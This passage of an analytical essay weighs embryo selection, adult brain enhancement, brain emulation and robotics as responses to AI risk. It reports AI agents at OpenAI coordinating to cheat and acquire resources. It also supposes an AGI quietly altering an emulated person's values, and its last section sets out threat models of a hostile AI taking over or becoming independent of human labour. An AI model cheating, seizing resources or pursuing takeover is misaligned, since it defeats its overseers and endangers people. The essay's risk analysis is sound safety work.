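The rules on editing embryos are stricter. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he edited the embryos of twin girls born in 2018.

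Most people also dislike the idea of testing embryos for intelligence, with approval between 13% and 28% in surveys collected by EA Forum. Opinion could change, as it did on IVF after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. But that would speed up enhancement only if the technology were ready, and selection over several generations isn't ready yet.

### When would the children be ready to help?

A child conceived now with the help of embryo selection would be 20 in about 2047. A child enhanced by one of the stronger methods would reach that age later. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, Benson-Tilsen suggests that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. If the money arrived in 2027 and the children needed 20 to 25 years to become researchers, they would start work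 between 2052 and 2062. The latest forecast for AGI, from the expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, had a median of 2050.

Even those dates leave no time for caution. One commenter expects doctors to enhance a first generation only slightly, watch those children grow up, and then attempt gains of 20 or 30 points in a second generation. He guesses this would take about 50 years. Regulators would probably insist on a similar approach, because parents can't undo a mistake in a child's genes.

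### Why treating adults may not be quicker

Adults who became smarter could start work on alignment at once. Benson-Tilsen reviewed ways to enhance adults in 2024 and found none with a clear path to a large effect. He dismissed sleep, stimulants and brain training as too weak. Editing genes in an adult's brain might raise IQ by 30 to 45 points at most, because many of the relevant genes do their work in childhood. Doctors would also have to get the editing molecules into billions of cells without damaging them.

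Brain implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections in 2024, and Benson-Tilsen thinks they would probably need more than a million to have a major effect on problem-solving. Each tenfold increase could take several years. Existing electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which is acceptable for a few thousand connections but not for millions. Linking two people's brains might need about a hundred times fewer connections, but Benson-Tilsen is not sure it would help them solve hard problems much better than talking does.

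Surgeons could instead implant extra neurons, perhaps a hundred million. Nobody can yet grow good enough neurons, and the implanted ones might not connect usefully to those already in the brain.

Benson-Tilsen expects research on any of these methods to take decades without a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can look for useful variants in billions of living people, but researchers with a new brain treatment have no comparable data. They would have to treat a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for new ways of thinking to develop. That would give them only one result, which practice at IQ tests could distort. They could use animals to test whether the treatment was safe, but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy. Embryo research also gets money and volunteers from parents who want healthy children, while few people have reason to pay for experimental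 brain surgery.

| Method | Possible gain in IQ | Time before anyone can use it | Time from use to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 5 to 10 embryos | 3–7 points | None | 20–25 years |
| Choosing among hundreds of embryos | 12–15 points | More than 5 years | 20–25 years |
| Several laboratory generations | About 50 points | 5–10 years with heavy funding, otherwise perhaps decades | 20–25 years |
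| Editing many genes in an embryo | Unknown | "Quite a few years" | 20–25 years |
| Editing genes in adult brains | At most 30–45 points | Probably decades | Months or years |
| Brain implants | Unknown | Probably decades | Months or years |

A funder who expects AGI soon might still prefer adult methods, despite these good reasons to doubt that they will work. Suppose an adult method would take 10 years and an embryo method 30, including childhood. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it hasn't arrived by year 10 is about eight times the chance that it hasn't arrived by year 30. The adult project would then be more likely to succeed before AGI arrives, even if its method were only a fifth as likely to work. If the annual chance is 2%, the ratio is only 1.5, and Benson-Tilsen's preference for embryo methods makes more sense.

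### Could people merge with AI instead?

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he hoped people could keep up with AI by connecting their brains to it. On this view, the brain itself doesn't have to be much better, because the computer supplies the extra intelligence.

A faster connection between brain and computer would help only if communication were holding people back. If a researcher spends ten hours thinking about a problem and one hour reading and typing, an implant that made the reading and typing instantaneous would save 9% of the time. Saving more would require the AI to do some of the thinking, but Benson-Tilsen objects that nobody knows how to write software that does useful work on the signals inside a brain. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom also thought implants would do little for healthy people.

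If the AI could do the thinking, a person merged with it might add very little. A company that used the AI alone would then have a faster and cheaper product, so competition would favor AIs over merged people.

Merging with AI also doesn't solve alignment. A misaligned AI could more easily manipulate a person whose brain it was connected to than someone who used it on a laptop and could close it. People would need to know that the AI was safe before connecting to it, and if they could establish that, they would have much less need to merge. Implants that connect parts of one brain, or the brains of different people, avoid this problem because they contain no AI.

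### The case that smarter people would lower the risk

Benson-Tilsen gives his reasons for supporting enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). The first is that Yudkowsky, whose judgment on the subject he trusts most, recommends it. He then applies the reversal test, which Bostrom helped to devise. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI, and today's level of intelligence doesn't happen to be the best possible, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce it.

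The answer to that question is less obvious than he assumes. Slightly less intelligent people might have taken another century to invent the computer. They would also have been worse at alignment, but they would have had longer to work on it. Benson-Tilsen himself later raised a different objection, that today's level of intelligence might be safer than a higher one because laws and customs have adapted to it.

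He also argues that good outcomes require more ideas than bad outcomes do. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, all but a few of the possible ways to build a very powerful AI would lead to disaster. Developers can try again if their AI is too weak, but not if it takes over, so they have to understand the problem beforehand. Extra intelligence should therefore help people who need to get AI right more than people who just need to get it working.

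This argument is more convincing than the reversal test because it gives a reason why intelligence would help safety researchers more than careless developers. But it holds only if careless developers can build AGI without new ideas. If AGI needs several more conceptual breakthroughs, brilliant people could supply those too.

Abundance created by enhanced people might also weaken the motive for building AGI. Companies justify the risk by promising cures, cheap energy and longer lives, which would be harder to do if millions of very able people were already delivering these. Benson-Tilsen admits in the FAQ that the effect is presumably not very large, since many developers want money, power or status. It would also come late, because AI has already begun to deliver scientific results and enhanced children would not do so for decades.

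Finally, smarter developers might recognise the danger themselves. Benson-Tilsen compares them to people who understand exponential growth well enough to fear a pandemic after its first thousand cases. He adds that developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from a large group of people who were clearly cleverer and better informed. He accepts that very intelligent people can also deceive themselves, especially when their income depends on it, but thinks this becomes harder as the danger becomes more concrete.

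One commenter on the second essay thinks that if intelligence did much to make people recognise dangers like AI and act on them, more highly intelligent people would already be doing so. Millions of people have IQs above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, even though it is now widely discussed. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking the question through, but expected to conclude that enhancement was valuable and that ways to improve other traits were too. People with IQs of 175 might behave differently, but the comment is a reason not to count on their good judgment.

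### The case that smarter people would raise the risk

The second essay lists every reason Benson-Tilsen could think of why enhancement might backfire. Its central distinction is between what he calls "Red" AI research, which takes ideas that already work and applies them in enormous training runs, and "Blue" research, which explores new ideas.

Blue research would probably gain more from brilliant people, because it is short of difficult ideas rather than money or equipment. It is also harder to regulate, because governments can find a large data centre by its chips and electricity use, but someone with an ordinary computer can develop a new theory of learning unnoticed. Red research would gain less directly, but its companies could afford to recruit the most able people. Many clever people enjoy technical puzzles they can work on alone, and AI already attracts them despite years of warnings.

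Extra talent may help alignment research less than it helps research on making AI more capable. Capabilities researchers can run thousands of experiments in parallel, see which ones succeed and combine the results. Alignment researchers have less to experiment on, because many of the hardest problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet. They often make progress by learning why a whole class of solutions can't work, and each researcher has to understand most of these results before contributing another. The work also demands patience and a willingness to find flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ tests don't measure.

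Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment gains most from a few extremely able people, whereas AI development also gains from many moderately able ones. If he is right, embryo selection, which parents can already buy, is the least helpful enhancement method. If 100,000 children were each chosen as the best of ten embryos, there would be about 4,200 more people with IQs above 130, but only about 19 more above 160.

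Human enhancement would help least with persuasion. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger but lack time and staff. Voters and officials need time to think about it and decide what they care about, and most would be too old to have been enhanced. AI could therefore develop faster while public opinion and the law changed at about the same speed as before.

An enhancement programme might also lead rivals to build AI faster. An AI company could hurry to finish before enhanced people were old enough to stop or replace it, and a government could do the same if another country refused to share its enhancement programme. This danger would begin as soon as the programme looked likely to succeed, perhaps twenty years before any of the children could help.

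Enhancement could also divide people who need to cooperate on AI. In a reply to *New cause area* (2026), Benson-Tilsen's appeal to philanthropists, one critic imagines that Bulgaria adopts enhancement and Romania bans it, and expects Bulgarians to start treating Romanians as inferior. Others point to the history of eugenics, in which governments sterilised people they considered unfit. Benson-Tilsen opposes any pressure on parents and wants the technology to be cheap and available to everyone, but as the first critic says, its inventors won't control how governments use it. D'Agostino notes in *Optimized Offspring* (2026) that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

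### Which side is right if AI development continues?

Enhancement could speed up alignment research and still leave people worse off. Suppose that, at today's pace, AGI needs 30 more years of research and alignment needs 40. Enhanced researchers start work in year 20, when AGI needs another 10 years and alignment another 20. If they make both fields ten times faster, AGI arrives in year 21 and the solution to alignment in year 22. AGI still comes first, and it comes nine years sooner than it would have without enhancement. In this example, researchers solve alignment before AGI arrives only if enhancement speeds up alignment research more than twice as much as it speeds up AI research.

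A moratorium changes the result. If governments halted AI development in year 20 but let alignment research continue, ordinary researchers would need the halt to last 20 years, while researchers working ten times faster would need only two. This example supports combining a halt with enhancement, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen all want to do.

The halt would also have to cover exploratory research, or at least remain enforceable despite it. Suppose a dangerous project needed 10,000 advanced chips, and inspectors could find any project that large. If enhanced researchers discovered how to train AI a thousand times more efficiently, the project would need only ten chips, and the inspectors would probably miss it. Governments might have to restrict the publication of some research on algorithms, and such a restriction is much harder to enforce than a limit on data centres.

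The case for human enhancement is therefore much stronger if there is a strict and lasting halt to AI development. If AGI arrives within 15 years, any enhanced children would still be at school, so the arguments on either side would matter little, except for the danger of a race.

### Is alignment short of ideas?

Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is so difficult that it will take philosophical insights no one now alive could reach. He compares today's researchers to ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon in 15 years. If he is right, a gain of 7 IQ points would be nearly useless, while a gain of 50 might be essential. In 2024 his target was an IQ of about 205, seven standard deviations above average, which would normally occur in about one person in a trillion.

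The comparison can also weaken his argument. The Greeks lacked metals, fuels, instruments and two thousand years of other people's discoveries, and a few more geniuses could not have supplied all of these quickly. If alignment similarly depends on a long series of experiments with advanced AI, smarter people would still have to wait for the results.

AI may also supply many of the ideas for alignment, leaving people mainly to judge whether its proposals are honest and correct. A few hundred enhanced people might be enough for that, but competing with AI as researchers could take millions of people.

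The main shortage may also be of willingness to use safety methods. Suppose researchers found a method that made AI safe but doubled the cost of training it. A company that feared its rivals might not use it, however brilliant the researchers were. Getting companies to use it would then take a law or a treaty, which Benson-Tilsen's own analysis suggests enhancement would speed up least.

If the problem is the judgment of voters and officials, raising average intelligence might matter more than producing geniuses. One reply to *New cause area* says that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that campaigns against lead paint, can raise children's IQs for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this is a high priority, but says it would not raise the highest level of ability, which is what he thinks alignment needs. Removing lead would also take a generation to affect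 who runs a government, but it requires no new technology and hardly anyone objects to it.

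## Would uploading human minds be a safer route than building AI?

Enhanced children would need twenty years or more to grow up, but brain emulation would start with an adult. If engineers could run a working model of an alignment researcher's brain on a computer, they could copy it, run the copies faster than a living brain and perhaps make them more intelligent. Supporters hope these digital people could do much of the work that companies want from AI, or at least oversee AI, while having ordinary human values.

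That hope depends on reproducing how a brain works inside. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that does this, and calls a model that only matches outward behaviour a "simulation". Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. A company could train the diary model today, but people would have little reason to trust it with a decision the writer had never faced.

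To build an emulation, researchers need a map of one person's brain that shows which cells connect to which, and how strongly. They also need to know how brain cells respond to signals and change over time.

### Mapping one person's brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined at roughly 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. No known method can map synapses throughout a living brain. Technicians would have to preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it up and photograph the pieces, so the person would die in the process or already be dead.

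To image a brain with electron microscopes, researchers would cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick, and software would trace each neuron from slice to slice. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its original width, so that researchers can see synapses with ordinary light microscopes. It also lets them label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show. The proteins matter because two synapses that look identical can behave differently.

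The images would take up around a million times more storage than the finished map. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, imaging a cubic millimetre records 10^15 points, and a human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At two bytes a point, the images would need about 2.4 × 10^21 bytes. The map would need only about 2 × 10^15 bytes if each synapse takes 100 bits to describe.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo on what early funding for emulation would achieve, estimates how many microscopes it would take to image a human brain. The best expansion microscopy method imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a whole brain. Another system is 56 times as fast, but its images are too blurred to show every connection. If engineers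 could combine its speed with the sharper images, 16,000 microscopes could image a brain in a year for about $4 billion. Using electron microscopes instead would cost about $100 billion.

Correcting the software's tracing errors has been an even bigger obstacle. In a cubic millimetre of human brain that researchers mapped in 2024, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take 150 million people a year of work. PATHFINDER, a Google system released in 2025, reportedly made checking 84 times faster, but the job would still take almost two million people a full year. The software will have to work with almost no human checking before anyone can map a whole human brain.

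Brain mapping is improving quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that the checking alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough. His estimate relies on PATHFINDER, expansion microscopy and "protein barcodes", which make neurons easier to trace by lighting each one up in its own colour. The non-profit laboratory E11 Bio has tried the barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A whole mouse brain is 50,000 times larger, so his figure is a forecast about methods that nobody has yet used on that scale.

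### Learning how brain cells change

Biophysicists have had good equations since the 1950s for how a neuron turns incoming signals into its own electrical pulses, which takes milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and how the brain grows and removes connections over days. These slower changes produce learning and memory. An emulation without them might behave like the original person for a few minutes, but it couldn't remember the beginning of a long conversation, let alone do research.

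The slow changes are hard to study because the microscopes that can see individual synapses in full detail work only on dead tissue, so researchers can't look at the same synapse again a day later. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways and preserving each one after a different interval. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough, because nobody has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has hundreds of types.

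Small errors in an emulation's rules could matter a lot. Antidepressants change how people respond emotionally, sedatives such as Valium impair memory, and lack of sleep does both, without rewiring the brain. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might differ from the original person in similar ways, but the effects wouldn't wear off.

### What worms, flies and mice have taught researchers

Scientists have known the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons, since 1986, but they still can't emulate the worm. As of 2026, the most advanced model of the whole animal, BAAIWorm, includes 136 of the neurons and a simulated body. It reproduces the zigzag path a worm takes towards an attractive chemical, but unlike a real worm, it can't learn.

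| Animal | Neurons | Share of the wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What the best models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, in about ten worms | About half | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Most of the brain, but too blurred to separate every neuron | Activity during feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | About 1% | Activity in part of the visual cortex |
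| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth | A few hundred neurons | Coarse signals from brain scans |

Sceptics often cite the worm as evidence that emulation won't work. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. It bends into loops, and its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, so software loses track of the neurons. He is right that a shortage of recordings explains part of the failure to emulate the worm, but the shortage is severe. A model trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity for about 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms.

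Wiring also explains less of the worm's behaviour than people once expected. Researchers stimulated its neurons one at a time and measured the responses of others, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. Even genetically identical worms can differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much those differences matter.

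The fruit fly gives more reason for optimism. In 2024 a group at Berkeley modelled more than 127,000 of its neurons, using the complete wiring map and only one adjustable number, the strength of a synapse. The model matched 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming. With only one number to adjust, the researchers could hardly have forced the model to fit, so the wiring must have supplied most of the information. But they tested it on two circuits that biologists already understood well. Unlike real neurons, the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, and the model can't reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

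The approach has to change for mice because light scatters in brain tissue. Microscopes can't see individual neurons more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface, and most of a mouse's brain is deeper than that. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain will probably never be possible. They propose learning how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the findings to larger brains. There is some evidence that this could work, since the size of a synapse in a mouse's brain reliably predicts its strength. But an emulation would need other properties too, and a synapse's strength is little help in predicting how it will change over time.

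The largest model of a human brain is still far from an emulation. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 AI chips at around a hundredth of normal speed. They had no map of the wiring, so they estimated it from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and the model doesn't have that person's memories.

### How long and how much?

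*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the longer report, says emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. If one of those succeeds, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could come ten years later and the human one 20 to 50 years later, as late as the 2090s.

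The memo's human model would also fall short of uploading. According to the memo, it would probably still be unable to learn and would represent a generic human brain, since capturing one person's memories and character is harder. A copy of a particular alignment researcher would therefore come later still.

AI will speed up some of this work, especially tracing neurons. Schons doubts it will speed up everything, because a project with dozens of steps moves at the pace of its slowest steps, and many of those involve handling tissue.

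The memo applies the same reasoning to a world that already has AGI. Growing neurons and working out the rules they follow would take 3 to 12 months, since each batch needs 1 to 3 months to mature. Scanning a mouse, running the emulation and comparing it with real mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human another 2 to 4. The stages mostly have to follow one another, because a scan that missed an important protein would destroy the brain for nothing. Six months in total would be very optimistic, and more than a year is more likely.

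An AGI that is also improving itself could change the world several times over in a year. Relying on AGI to work out the rules is also a problem, because people who can trust it to do that have much less need for emulated humans. An untrustworthy AGI could slightly alter the emulated person's values, and people might blame the change on the strange experience of being uploaded.

### Would an emulated person be worth the price?

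To estimate running costs, the memo starts from a moderately detailed model by Zanichelli and colleagues, which treats each neuron as five connected parts and updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. This takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. Nearly all of those operations are unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire only one to five times a second. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would reduce the total by a factor of 10 to 50.

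Memory then becomes the limit. The computer must store the current state of every synapse, including the extra data needed for learning, which takes about 3.5 × 10^15 bytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, holds 8 × 10^10 bytes, so one emulation needs about 40,000 of them. The memo's central figure is 20,000, which assumes engineers can discard over two-fifths of the data by deleting the weakest synapses. Its lowest figure, 10,000, assumes they can discard about 70%. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work after either cut, so I would treat 40,000 as the safer estimate.

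At $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. An emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. Beyond that, the chips could not calculate and exchange signals quickly enough. The table shows the cost of writing a 2,000-word memo that takes a person three hours.

| Writer | Cost |
|---|---|
| Human expert at $200 an hour | $600 |
| Emulation at human speed | $120,000 |
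| Emulation at five times human speed | $24,000 |
| Current AI model, 3,000 tokens (word fragments) at $10–30 per million | 3 to 9 cents |

The cost figure for the AI excludes any hidden reasoning it does before writing. If that reasoning were a hundred times as long as the visible text, the cost would still be only $3 to $9.

If chips became half as expensive every two years, an emulation running at five times human speed would match the human expert's price in about eleven years. Engineers might also cut costs through distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. One estimate puts the brain's useful computation at 10^15 operations a second, which a single H100 can manage on some kinds of calculation. If distillation reduced the computation to that level, an emulated expert might cost a few dollars an hour. But a network that imitated someone accurately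 for a few seconds could still diverge from how that person's beliefs would develop over a year. Costs could also be far higher, because nobody has settled how much biological detail an emulation needs. Depending on the answer, a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the computing needed for a human brain anywhere from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second.

The memo makes a convincing case that emulations could not compete with AI for ordinary work. Cost is a weaker objection to running a few of them for a special purpose. One emulation would cost about $350 million a year and twenty would cost $7 billion, which a government could afford if it believed they would prevent a catastrophe. The government would still have to explain why living experts could not do the same job for a tiny fraction of the price.

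### Can emulated people make AI safer?

The basic argument for emulation is that a copied person would inherit the original's goals, whatever those were. Researchers would not have to work out how to specify human values, as they do when they try to give an AI good goals.

The memo's main objection is that this is true only of an accurate copy. Given how strongly drugs and lack of sleep affect people, a first attempt might produce someone who is effectively drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy would have no body, could meet its own duplicates, and would depend on whoever owned the computer. People sometimes become untrustworthy in much less strange circumstances. Testing might reveal insanity, but a slow change in loyalties would be harder to detect.

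The author also doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI, since developers can inspect an AI's internal workings and train and test it for years. This argument is less persuasive after the summer of 2026, when AI agents inside OpenAI coordinated to cheat and acquire resources despite such inspection and testing. A faithful copy of a decent person would probably be safer than an AI, but it would be hard to know whether the copy was faithful.

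Supporters most often propose copying a few trusted people and running them at high speed during the most dangerous period. A hundred copies of the best alignment researcher could work together and share that researcher's judgment, but they would also share the same blind spots. The memo argues that emulations would arrive too late, cost too much and run only a few times faster than people. It forecasts that the world will have AI computing equivalent to 40 million H100 chips at the end of 2026, 1% of which would support about twenty emulations.

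A more ambitious plan is to enhance an emulation step by step until it becomes a superintelligence that started out human. But companies could improve ordinary AI more cheaply in the meantime, so the plan requires a halt to AI development. It also requires far larger changes to the brain than those that already alter people's personalities. After each change, someone would have to judge whether the emulation still had the same values, and eventually the emulation would be much more intelligent than whoever was judging it.

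Finally, researchers could study an emulation to learn how human values work, then build AI that has them. This would need only a few emulations, so the running cost matters less. The memo replies that language models already contain a detailed picture of human values, and that psychologists can interview living people without killing them. This is only a partial answer, because a model can describe human values without sharing them, and the hard problem is getting an AI to act on them. Knowing how a brain turns values into motives might help with that. The memo argues more convincingly that if neuroscience can explain how the brain produces motives, it will probably do so long before anyone finishes an emulation.

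Most of these plans therefore depend on a moratorium, which is why the memo's estimate of their value assumes one. But exempting emulation would make a moratorium harder to enforce. Each emulated person would need tens of thousands of AI chips, about as many as inspectors would be looking for. A project with permission to emulate people could use the same chips to train AI, so governments would have to supervise it as closely as any AI company.

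Schons first took up emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI. Because AI is advancing so fast, he is now less sure that emulation would help, and he puts more weight on its value for medicine and neuroscience.

### Would AI companies benefit first?

Bostrom argued in 2014 that emulation could increase the danger even if emulated people were perfectly safe. One reason was that work on emulation could spill over into neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, AI. Another was that humanity would still have to deal with the dangers of superintelligent AI after facing those of emulation.

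Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. If emulation comes first and carries a 10% risk of its own, and emulated researchers then cut the risk from AI to 25%, the total is higher than before:

1 − (0.90 × 0.75) = 0.325

Uploading minds first is safer only if emulated researchers reduce the risk from AI below about 22%. They might well do so with decades to work on alignment, but not if AI arrived a year after they did.

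One critic has recently developed Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI into a case against nearly all emulation research. Some brain mechanisms are far easier to study than others, so researchers will be able to build partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how one kind of neuron learns, long before they understand the whole brain. A partial emulation can't be used to upload anyone, but it could be very useful to an AI company, which needs only the mechanisms that make brains intelligent. On this view, solving anything between 5% and 95% of the problem makes the world more dangerous, and only the last few per cent makes it safer.

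The critic sees a precedent in AI safety research. People who studied how to make AI safe had to study how AI works, and some of what they learned helped companies build more powerful systems before anyone had made them safe. Secrecy might prevent the same thing from happening with emulation, but keeping the results secret for twenty years seems unrealistic. An emulation project would need microscopists, chemists, neuroscientists and programmers, most of whom now work in separate university laboratories and expect to publish.

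Using machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation would make the problem worse. If scientists can't measure how a neuron learns, they can train an artificial network to do something equally useful and insert that instead. The result might behave like the original person for thirty seconds, then become less and less human as the artificial parts learned in their own way. It would also be more capable than the incomplete emulation, so the project would have used brain data to build a new kind of AI.

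Researchers already fill gaps this way in animals. One team built a model from the wiring of part of a fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown properties of its neurons until the model could detect motion. The model responded much as real fly neurons do, so training doesn't always make a model less like the brain it is based on. But the researchers could check their model against decades of experiments on fly vision. Nobody has comparable data on how a human brain forms moral judgments, where an undetected error would matter most.

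The memo's author thinks the danger is small, because AI now owes so little to neuroscience. By a generous count, neuroscience influenced a fifth of the major advances in the whole history of neural networks, 5% of those in the past fifteen years and almost none in the past five. The author assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of future progress in AI and that about $1.4 billion a year goes to the relevant kind of neuroscience. A single grant of $100 million would then bring AI forward by:

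0.03 × (0.1 / 1.4) × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

The estimated speedup doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, because a later arrival makes the grant a smaller share of total spending but also leaves more progress for it to speed up. Even the memo's high estimate, which allows for a breakthrough in understanding the brain, is only four days.

Even a day could matter, because the expected benefit is also tiny. By the memo's estimate, the same $100 million would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.03 basis points, or 3 in a million.

 

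Whether the lost time outweighs that benefit depends on how much safety research lowers the risk. If a year of research lowers it by one percentage point, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes, losing 0.8 days raises the risk by about 22 in a million, seven times the benefit. If a year lowers it by 0.125 points, the figure Open Philanthropy used, the increase is about 3 in a million, which cancels the benefit. The memo's own numbers therefore give little reason to fund emulation as protection against AI.

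The estimate also covers only a small grant. A programme large enough to finish a human emulation might cost $30 billion, for which the same formula would give about eight months. The formula is unreliable at that scale because not all of the money could go to equally useful work. The eight-month figure may also be too low, because emulation research, unlike most neuroscience, aims directly at how brains learn, which is what AI companies would most like to know.

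Emulation research is most likely to help, and also most likely to do harm, if AI companies still lack an important idea for building AGI. AGI may then be decades away and emulation might arrive in time, but the brain is an obvious place to find the missing idea. If the companies can reach AGI with their present methods, partial emulations will add little to their progress, but AGI will also arrive long before anyone can upload a person.

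### Is it safer to map only the wiring?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, looks good for reducing the risk from AI. Researchers can map a brain without working out its learning algorithm, the part an AI company could most easily use. A map records what one brain has already learned, which is much less useful for building a new mind than the learning algorithm would be.

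The critic of emulation research accepts little of this. In the critic's view, a map that made powerful emulations feasible would have to contain powerful information, which other people could use too. The fly model of motion detection supports the critic, since its builders started with the wiring and used training to fill in the rest. But the training required a task that the circuit was known to perform, and researchers don't yet know what most circuits in the human brain do.

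Mapping would be safest if an AI company had already discovered how brains learn. Mapping could then no longer cause that discovery, and a finished map could shorten the remaining work on emulation if it recorded the right information. Most existing maps show the shapes of neurons but few of their proteins, and nobody can be sure which proteins to record until someone knows the rules of learning. A laboratory that mapped a mouse brain today might therefore have to scan another one later. It could reduce that risk by keeping some of the preserved tissue, so that researchers could label more proteins once they knew which ones mattered.

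## Which technologies would make a hostile AI more dangerous if they came sooner?

Partial brain emulation could bring AI sooner by giving companies new ideas. Other technologies could make AI more dangerous once it exists, by doing jobs it would otherwise need people to do. Today an AI depends on people to mine ore, mend power lines, run chip factories and fight. As long as it does, a hostile AI has a reason to keep people alive, and people have a chance to refuse to help it.

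### What does an AI still need from people?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to run the power stations and chip factories, and the robots that repair them. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy itself. The research group AI Impacts adds that an AI could not be sure it could run its whole supply chain until it had tried, so killing everyone first would be reckless. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records an optimist's version of the argument, in which superintelligence will arrive before AI can survive alone, so if it wrecked civilisation, it would die out and some people would live.

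In their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee guess that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Cotra wants someone to calculate this number properly and track it as it falls. Once it reaches thousands, an AI could manage with a small group of people who were coerced or had willingly changed sides.

An AI's dependence on human workers protects people from extinction much better than from takeover. An AI could control the world and still have people do its manual work, perhaps directing them through wearable cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this will be possible at least a decade before robots can replace the workers, though he hopes nobody would tolerate it.

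Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when dependence is enough to keep people well off. Suppose an AI cares nothing for people and could produce a fraction θ of its full output without them. If it gives people a share x of all resources in return for their help, it keeps 1 − x, so it gains only if 1 − x is greater than θ. People gain only if x is greater than x_h, the share that would leave them as well off as they were before AI. A deal that benefits both can exist only if:

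θ < 1 − x_h

If AI made resources five times as productive in human hands, people could keep their old standard of living with a fifth of them, and a deal with the AI would be possible until it was 80% independent of people. If the AI were fully independent, people would keep that standard of living only if they could threaten to destroy more than a fifth of its output. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. How quickly that happens depends largely on the technologies below.

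People also depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can have the legal right and physical access needed to switch an AI off, but no other way of doing the work. Automation makes this worse, because fewer people remember how to do the job. Backup systems and regular practice working without AI would help.

### General-purpose robots

Robots that could do any manual job would end an AI's need for manual workers, the largest group of people it depends on. Factories now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, at about $30,000 to $150,000 each, but the robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough AI to control them, which could change quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also a problem. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can work for decades, whereas a robot would never pay for itself if its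 elbow motor wore out every week.

If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually, factories would have made about 10 million after ten years. That roughly fits Cotra's forecast that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, provided that each robot can replace a worker. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median forecast is 50 years. He once expected sidewalk delivery robots to be everywhere soon, because they worked well and seemed useful, but six years later they still weren't.

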